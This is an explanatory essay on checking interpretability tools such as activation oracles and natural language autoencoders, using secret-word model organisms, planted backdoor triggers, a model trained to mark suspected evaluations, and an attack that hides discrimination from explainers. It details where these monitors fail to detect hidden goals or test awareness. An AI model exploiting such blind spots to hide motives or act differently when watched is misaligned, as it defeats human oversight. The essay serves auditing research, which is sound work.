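Activation verbalisers are language models that describe another model's activations in words. They produce many sentences such as "the model suspects that this is a test", which researchers can't check the way they check a circuit, by running it on its own and seeing whether it reproduces the model's answers. The sentences are easy to believe because they are fluent, but how far to trust them depends partly on how the verbaliser learned to write them.

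### Training on questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model under study and fine-tuned it on about a million examples. For each example, they ran the original model on a text and recorded one or more activation vectors. They then gave the copy a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the copy's second layer, they added each recorded vector $v$ to the copy's own activation $h$ at a placeholder:

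$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$. Training adjusts the copy until it tends to give the right answer, which the researchers know from the text. Some questions are yes-or-no classifications, some are about instructions in the model's system prompt, and some ask for up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations.

Because the right answers come from the text, an oracle can do well by guessing the text from the activations and answering from that guess. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The answer may be correct, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the text. They also suspect that the activations often don't contain the answers to the system-prompt questions, and that training on these questions therefore teaches the oracle to guess.

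### Training by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and uses two networks: a verbaliser writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method and used it on Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

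Both networks begin as copies of the model under study. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's description from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. In the main stage of training, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours those with a small error $\|h - R(z)\|^2$. A penalty keeps its writing close to its initial style. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

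The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

Claude wrote its descriptions without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases. If an NLA later describes a model as expecting the third item of a list, the activation may contain that expectation, or the verbaliser may have learned that Claude tends to write such descriptions. Asking Claude whether the description sounds plausible would not distinguish between these possibilities.

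Reinforcement learning may not correct bad guesses, because a description may not have to be true to allow good reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from deliberately implausible descriptions reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

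### What does the reconstruction score reward?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï proves a version of this. Suppose a verbaliser swaps the words "cat" and "dog" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. If $\pi$ is the swap, the new reconstructor is $R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z))$, and

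$$\|h - R'(\pi(z))\|^2 = \|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

The score is the same, but a person who reads about a dog will be wrong every time. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that readers will learn something true.

Such private codes seem to be a small part of the problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This counts against codes that depend on exact wording, though a consistent swap of meanings could survive translation. Denamganaï tested a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. It was no worse than the original reconstructor at separating true accounts from false ones for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, but the original did somewhat better for one on Gemma-3-12B.

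A more likely problem is text that is partly wrong but still useful to the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) gives the example of a passage about a musician whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description contained three different invented names, but it was right that the passage was giving someone's real name, and that may be enough to help the reconstructor.

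The score can also fail to reward a true and informative description. Lek and colleagues point out that when all vectors have length 1, the smallest expected error is $2 - 2\|\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the other two still average to zero, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. Ruling out candidates helps with this task. Flow-NLA limited the growth of unsupported claims on three models, but they acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording.

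### How much do the descriptions make up?

Researchers call fluent but false details confabulation. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA's description included the false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, and this rate stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims.

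Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. The researchers also retrained NLAs on three models and found that an index combining unsupported claims with writing faults rose with reconstruction quality, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. An improving reconstruction score is therefore no sign that the descriptions are becoming more truthful. The correlations do not prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

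These figures come from checking claims against the text. A claim that the model is planning a particular rhyme might be true even though nothing in the text supports it. People most want an NLA to describe the model's thinking, but the text usually isn't enough to tell whether those descriptions are true.

The descriptions still contain a lot of information. In tests by Lek and colleagues, a language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Denamganaï's experiments help explain how the descriptions can be this informative and still contain so many false claims. For each of about 90 conversations per model, Denamganaï took a short true account and made rival accounts by changing one or two details. A score of 0% means a reader did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% is perfect. On Qwen, readers scored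 58% to 74% at matching an account to the right conversation. A language model reading the descriptions scored only 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma at telling the true account from its rivals, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation instead.

Checking an NLA against a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss errors in specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the two generally agree strongly, but that the NLA's claims are often more specific than the concepts an SAE captures. In one case, an NLA named a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. An SAE latent for Korean history would still match that description. Such agreement supports the description's theme but does not check its details. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice to read descriptions for themes and confirm findings by other methods.

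### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervention. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

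This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a different description might produce a similar direction. A second experiment did not name the desired output. The model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the edited state affects the choice, but notes that this state could be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards some output rather than a belief about rewards.

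The same objection applies to the claim that NLAs detect when Claude believes it is being tested. The descriptions showed signs of this belief more or less often, as predicted, when researchers steered the model's activations or made the test prompts more realistic. But a state that represents only how artificial a prompt looks would probably have changed in the same way.

### Secrets with a known answer

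A better test uses a fact that the experimenter knows and the text does not contain. In the secret-word test, researchers train a model to give hints about one word without ever writing it. They record the model's activations on a prompt such as "Hint me" and ask the verbaliser for the word. Text inversion can't recover the word, since it isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

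Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the test to NLAs. They ran each secret-keeping model and the original model on the same input, subtracted one activation from the other and had the NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's message. The text there is the same whatever the secret is, so the word almost certainly came from the activations.

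These deliberately planted secrets may be easier to find than what a model learns in ordinary training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used facts that nobody had planted, such as a writer's native language and the period when a book was written. They asked Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text itself. As with a probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

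Bazzani and Mossing also tracked their scores during training. All of them improved over the first 100 steps, but accuracy on the book's period later fell while the reconstruction score kept rising. A developer who used the reconstruction score to decide when to stop would have trained too long to get the best accuracy on period. The researchers then added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones where it could verify them. The claims it could verify became much more accurate, but because training now optimises for their accuracy, it is a less reliable guide to how accurate the other claims are.

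They had less success getting the NLA to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer from Qwen3-8B, which they checked by rerunning the model without the hint. No change to the NLA's training clearly improved detection, and one explanation they offer is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models and found that a linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. The information was therefore present in those models' activations but missing from the descriptions. The probe is a fair standard here because its labels came from rerunning the model.

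### Does an oracle know when it is right?

In an audit nobody knows the secret, so a reliable measure of a verbaliser's confidence would help. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared several measures on four oracles. They combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the secret-keeping model and 3 questions for the oracle, which gave 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle.

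In one method, the oracle rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another sampled 20 answers and used the share that matched the most common answer as the confidence. A third, forced choice, listed the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities the oracle gave them. The last three columns show the probability that a random correct answer got a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

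| Oracle | Correct when answering freely | Stated confidence | Agreement of twenty samples | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Stated confidence gave no useful signal. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Forced choice worked best and also raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%, but it requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal does not have.

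Checking for agreement requires no such list and can be a useful filter. In a separate secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples gave it. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the items.

Even so, agreement among samples from one oracle measures consistency, not accuracy. The samples share the same weights and activations and differ only in the random choice of words, so they lack the independence that made two methods better than one. If the oracle has a 90% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, about 18 of the 20 samples will give that answer, and taking a thousand samples would only measure the 90% more precisely.

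The level of agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which the tester chooses. A language model gives its most likely answer more often at a lower temperature. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, the average gap between agreement and accuracy was 61 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3 and 5 points at 1.5, although accuracy was about the same at both. Torrielli and colleagues needed five secret words with known answers to choose a good temperature.

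Agreement predicted correctness in these tests because the oracles tended to vary their answers more when they were wrong. That pattern might not hold in a real audit. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic words such as "secret". An oracle that has learned what hidden goals usually sound like could give wrong answers that are more consistent and convincing. A second oracle would help only if it made different mistakes, and all four oracles in the study were trained with the same recipe.

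### When an oracle and a probe disagree

Training can also make an oracle consistently miss something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on their activations. Training an oracle on the model that hid "leaf", for example, made it worse at finding "leaf". In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their hidden word.

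The oracle may have learned to ignore the hidden word because the word was in the background of every training example and never helped with the answer. Probes could still detect the word inside the oracle when the oracle failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to changes that training had made in the oracle's middle and later layers. Repeated sampling would be a poor safeguard against this failure, because every sample comes from the same oracle.

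An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. In the calibration study, too, forced choice found the secret word in a third to a half of the cases where the free answer had named none of the candidates. If a probe detects a concept that the oracle does not report, the oracle's training is the first explanation to check. An easy way to do this is to try an oracle that was not trained on the suspect model.

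However, the probe is not necessarily right when it disagrees with a written description. Bersia and Gaintseva warn that activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and test data for their probes of the hiding models. Those probes could have scored well by recognising which model produced an activation.

The opposite disagreement, where the oracle names a concept that a probe cannot find, is also ambiguous. The oracle may have guessed, or it may have picked up information that a linear probe misses. The concept may also have come from the verbaliser's own weights. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, auditors investigated a model with a hidden motive, using an NLA built from copies of that model. According to Anthropic, they identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without an NLA. A verbaliser built from the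 suspect model can therefore sometimes help expose what that model hides. But this verbaliser began with the same hidden knowledge in its weights, so a description that named the motive could have come from there. Such a description would still give the auditor a valuable lead, but it would not show that the activation encoded the motive.

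## Which checks do not depend on another interpretability method?

An auditor can check a description of a model's hidden motive against the true motive only if somebody already knows it. Researchers can know it in advance by building the model themselves or by planting a cause of its behaviour. When neither is possible, they can still test whether an explanation predicts something the model has not yet done. These checks depend much less on other interpretability methods, but researchers may still rely partly on those methods when they have to establish what the model really uses.

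### Models with a known calculation

The simplest mechanism to know in advance is a sum. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models of the form

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where term $j$ depends only on the features in the set $D_j$. Take $F = 2x_1 + x_2 x_3$ with inputs of 3, 4 and 5. The terms contribute 6 and 20. An attribution method gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ separate scores, so Carmichael and Scheirer add those two scores before comparing them with 20.

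One study tested five explanation methods on 2,000 synthetic models. SHAP did best, and every method got worse as the models had more features and more complicated interactions. The study also fitted additive models to real datasets and measured the cosine distance between each explanation and the true contributions, where 0 is a perfect match in direction. SHAP's average distance was never above 0.049, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

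SHAP had an advantage in this comparison. Exact SHAP values for $x_2$ and $x_3$ always add up to the term's contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back. SHAP would therefore match the truth by definition, and any error would come from estimating the values. LIME reports slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiply by the feature's value. For a term $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, although the term contributes 9. LIME could therefore score worse even if it had found the correct slope. The comparison also can't detect errors within a group, since scores of 50 and −30 for $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same sum as 10 and 10.

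Some facts about a model follow from algebra alone. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, as *AttributionLab* did, so that each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In one network, certain features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores, so these features cannot affect them. Every attribution method they tried had an error of zero on this network except DeepLIFT, whose average error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that Captum, a popular software library, applied in the wrong place. With the step in the right place, the error fell to zero. Comparing DeepLIFT with another method would have shown that the two disagreed, but not which was wrong.

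For most of their other networks, Lee and colleagues worked out the correct scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero. Those tests therefore make the same assumption as deletion tests about what it means for an input to be absent.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, extends this approach to transformers. It converts a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into weights that carry it out. The researcher then knows which component performs which step without running an experiment. But Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions, whereas trained networks often represent many features in overlapping directions. A method that does well on a compiled network may fail when features overlap.

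InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses trained weights instead. The researchers choose a program, assign each of its steps to a component and train the network until the components behave like the steps. Suppose the program checks brackets by counting the left ones, counting the right ones and comparing the totals. During training, the researchers copy the activation of the "left count" component from a text with three left brackets into a text with two of each kind, and penalise the network if it does not then answer "unbalanced". They also penalise any change in the output when they replace the activations of components that have no assigned step.

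The weights of InterpBench's models look more natural than compiled ones, but the "true" circuit is the one that responds correctly when someone swaps activations. Circuit-finding methods based on patching look for the same property, so InterpBench may suit them better than it suits other methods. It can still expose flawed scoring methods. Geng and colleagues used it to find that replacing activations with zeros made many altered circuits score better than the true one.

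### Planted triggers and removable parts

Researchers can also add a known cause to an otherwise ordinary network. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, retrained image classifiers on data in which some images carried a watermark and a false label. The classifiers learned to give that label whenever the watermark was present. The tester then applies an attribution method to the false prediction and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with those from the same image without the watermark. If the method has found the watermark, the false prediction should soon disappear. Using the original image's pixels avoids much of the usual difficulty of choosing replacement values.

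Among nine methods, those that score individual pixels using gradients generally found the watermark better than those that use coarse activation maps, such as Grad-CAM. Yang and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the settings for each type of method, such as whether to ignore the sign of the scores, so the comparison shows how well the methods find triggers after being tuned to find them. It leaves out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, partly because they need so much computation.

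The benchmark also assumes that the network uses the whole watermark. A successful backdoor shows that the watermark as a whole changes the prediction, but the network may respond to only part of it. If the watermark covers 400 pixels and the network uses 40 of them, a faithful map might highlight only 10% of the watermark and score poorly. This could be why making the watermark more visible did not help the methods find more of it, although Yang and colleagues suggest a different reason. A tester could restore one part of the image at a time to see which pixels matter, but that is a deletion test. Using an attribution method to identify those pixels would make the benchmark circular.

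Lee and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem. They trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. In the version that responded more reliably, a method that removes one word at a time gave the trigger 100% of the attribution, while Shapley value sampling gave it 67%, LIME 37% and integrated gradients 4%. In the less reliable version, the word-removal method gave the trigger only 8%. Since the method was the same, the drop presumably reflects a difference between the models. A researcher who tested only the less reliable version could easily have blamed the method.

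Removing a whole part of an object is more natural than covering pixels. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth wrote a program that draws 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can redraw any bird without its beak. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such pictures are familiar to the network.

This gives two kinds of evidence about what a network uses. The first is logical. If two species differ only in their tails, a classifier that reliably tells them apart must use the tail. The second is a measurement of how far the output falls when one part is removed. Hesse and colleagues correlated these falls with the importance each explanation gave to the parts. They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found that all of them were weak on this kind of correctness.

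Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement assumes a simplified version of the network would process each part separately. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either may barely change the output, just as with $\min(a+b, 1)$. An explanation that credited both parts would then score badly. The evidence from logic doesn't have this problem, but it shows only that the network uses some sufficient set of parts, not how much each one matters.

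### A model that marks its own suspicions

Unlike a trigger, an internal state has no location in the input. Secret-word tests avoid this problem by hiding the same word in every conversation. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, wanted to label a state that varies from prompt to prompt, which is whether a language model recognises that someone is testing it. Developers usually look for this in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

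The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of evaluation from the model's written reasoning but kept the symbol. When told that it belonged to this family, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and to 14.8% of its answers to real users' requests. When also told that nobody was evaluating it, it added the symbol to fewer than 1% of its answers on every dataset.

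Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether interpretability methods could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. They built them all from the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each, measured just before the written reasoning begins. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

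| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' requests | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with signs of a test | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Requests edited to look artificial | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method worked reliably across all four datasets, and even these figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. As a null control, they ran 12 neutral directions through the same procedure as the probes. The 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores had a median of 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. This comparison is demanding because a different neutral direction could score highest on each dataset, but it shows how easily a direction with no intended connection to evaluation can look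 informative.

All three types of method were near chance on the requests edited to look artificial. Four of the probes were built from pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". All four scored below 0.5 on real users' requests, although for at least one of them the difference from chance was within the margin of error. Similar averages don't prove that the four probes classified each prompt the same way. But because they were built the same way, someone who used one to confirm another could have found good agreement between two detectors that did not work.

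One of these four probes had passed an intervention test. Adding its direction to the activations raised the share of marked answers to real users from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9%. But as a detector on the same kind of prompt, the probe scored 0.477. Adding a direction can therefore change a behaviour even if that direction doesn't normally distinguish the cases where the behaviour occurs.

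The symbol is also an imperfect label for awareness. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with what the original model wrote about the same prompts. The trained model marked 72.4% of its answers where the original had written that a question looked like a test question, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. But it marked only 10.6% where the original had written that the user's purpose might be to test it, compared with 23.7% elsewhere. The symbol therefore seems to track the form of the question much more than suspicion about the user's motives. In one set of simulated office tasks, the trained model marked only 0.4% of its answers even when told it was being evaluated.

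A probe that correctly detected suspicion about motives could therefore do badly in this comparison. The extra training may also have moved the relevant information to directions that tools built from the original model do not read. The results are good evidence that these tools cannot predict the symbol reliably, but weaker evidence that they cannot detect awareness of any kind.

### Predicting what the model will do

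An explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour, and anyone can check such a prediction without knowing the mechanism. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score called AXE. For each case, AXE keeps only the few features the explanation ranks highest. It finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for this case. The score is how often these predictions are right.

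AXE was tested on models built with the attack by Slack and colleagues, which hides discrimination from SHAP or LIME. The correct explanation names the protected attribute, such as race. AXE ranked it above the misleading alternatives in all ten comparisons. Two other scores, which alter the input and measure the change in output, did so in only seven and three of the ten. AXE has an advantage here because it uses only real cases, where the discrimination is not hidden.

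However, a feature can predict the output without influencing it. If postcode always matches race in the data, an explanation that names postcode will get the same AXE score as one that names race, even if the model never uses postcode. To tell which one the model uses, someone would have to change one without the other, which would create the kind of artificial case that AXE avoids. Similarly, in the additive model, scores of 6, 50 and −30 add up to exactly the model's output of 26, although they badly misrepresent how $x_2$ and $x_3$ contribute. Carmichael and Scheirer found that the methods whose scores best reproduced the output were not always the most faithful. The rank correlation between faithfulness and how well the scores reproduced the output was as low as 0.20 for one kind of model and dataset.

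If a method only has to do a job, such as flagging conversations in which a model suspects a test, its mechanism may not matter, but it has to beat the simplest alternative. In the study by Donnelly and colleagues, the reasoning problems began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, while the best probe in the table scored 0.850. They also put the oracle's questions to the original model, which lacked the oracle's special training. The best version of this baseline reached a median of 0.580, compared with 0.632 for the oracle, so the training had added little.

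### Should developers compete on these benchmarks?

A planted cause, such as a watermark that developers inserted themselves, is useful only as a stand-in for causes that nobody knows. Language-model developers often try to get the highest score on a benchmark of coding or mathematics problems, which makes some sense because solving such problems is close to what users want, whereas finding a known watermark is not useful in itself. Tuning a method to find watermarks may also make them a worse stand-in for unknown causes. Bazzani and Mossing faced the same problem when they rewarded a verbaliser for claims they could verify.

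The case for using these benchmarks anyway is that the alternatives are worse. Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, but argue that only a synthetic model is guaranteed to behave as expected. Carmichael and Scheirer add that we should not expect a method that fails on a simple additive model to succeed on a more complicated network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend *SynthSAEBench* similarly.

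Failures on simple hand-built models do not always carry over to trained ones, though. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, where some features cancel the effect of others, integrated gradients had an average error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on a network trained to do the same task. They suspect that the hand-built network drives gradients to exactly zero, while a trained one spreads the cancellation over many neurons. A failure is therefore worth investigating, but it only sometimes justifies rejecting the method.

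Planted causes are still the best available way to check a method against the truth. Developers can reduce their main weakness as a target by using some of them to find faults and leaving the final test to someone else, who chooses a kind of trigger the developers have not seen. Hesse and colleagues also recommend testing on natural images alongside their synthetic birds.

### A validation plan for a new attribution method

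Suppose a team has a new attribution method, M, and a classifier that marks customers' messages as urgent. To score a word, M uses a language model to reword the rest of the message in many ways, then averages the word's gradient times input over the reworded messages.

The team should first write down a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, if M gives a word a score of $s$, replacing that word with a neutral one will lower the classifier's raw score for "urgent" by about $s$. The claim applies to ordinary customer messages and to changes of one word at a time. It does not imply that M describes how the classifier reasons.

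Next, the team lists what M has in common with each reference method.

| Reference | What it shares with M | What agreement could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients, one score per word | Rewording the other words makes little difference |
| LIME | Altered messages, one score per word | Gradients are an adequate substitute for measured changes in output |
| Words that people highlight | None of the calculation | The scores are plausible |

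Integrated gradients and LIME both give each word a single score, so their agreement with M can't show that single scores are adequate when words interact.

As a null control, the team runs M on a copy of the classifier with random weights. If M still highlights "server" and "down" in a message about a broken server, the plausibility of those words is not evidence for M. The team should also run M twice on the real classifier to check that M's scores are not just noise.

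Then it creates a known cause by retraining a copy of the classifier to label any message containing the word "teal" as urgent, and checks this on 500 new messages. Inserting "teal" should change the prediction, removing the word should change the prediction back, and inserting other rare words should have no effect. These checks use only the classifier's outputs. M should then rank "teal" first in messages where it caused the prediction, but not when M is applied to the original classifier on the same messages. With 200 messages, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

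In a second copy, either "teal" or "maple" should be enough on its own. When a message contains both words, replacing only one changes almost nothing, so M's claim requires both scores to be near zero. A method that splits the credit equally between the two words would fail this test, although its scores might support a different claim.

The team also needs to predict the result of an intervention that it did not use while developing M. Suppose M gives "server" a score of 1.2 and "down" a score of 0.9. If the team wants users to add scores, it should record a prediction, before running the classifier, that replacing both words will lower the output by 2.1. If the output falls by only 1.3, the words' effects overlap and adding their scores exaggerates their combined effect. Over many such messages, M's predictions should have a smaller average error than a simple baseline, such as each word's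 average effect in earlier messages.

Finally, the team collects 100 messages for which M and integrated gradients rank different words as the most important. It replaces each of the two words in turn and records which replacement has the larger effect. If M's word has the larger effect in 52 messages, the team has no good reason to prefer M for this claim. If M's word has the larger effect in 80 messages overall but in only 5 of the 20 that contain a negation, such as "this is not urgent", the team should publish both figures and warn users not to rely on M for messages with negations.
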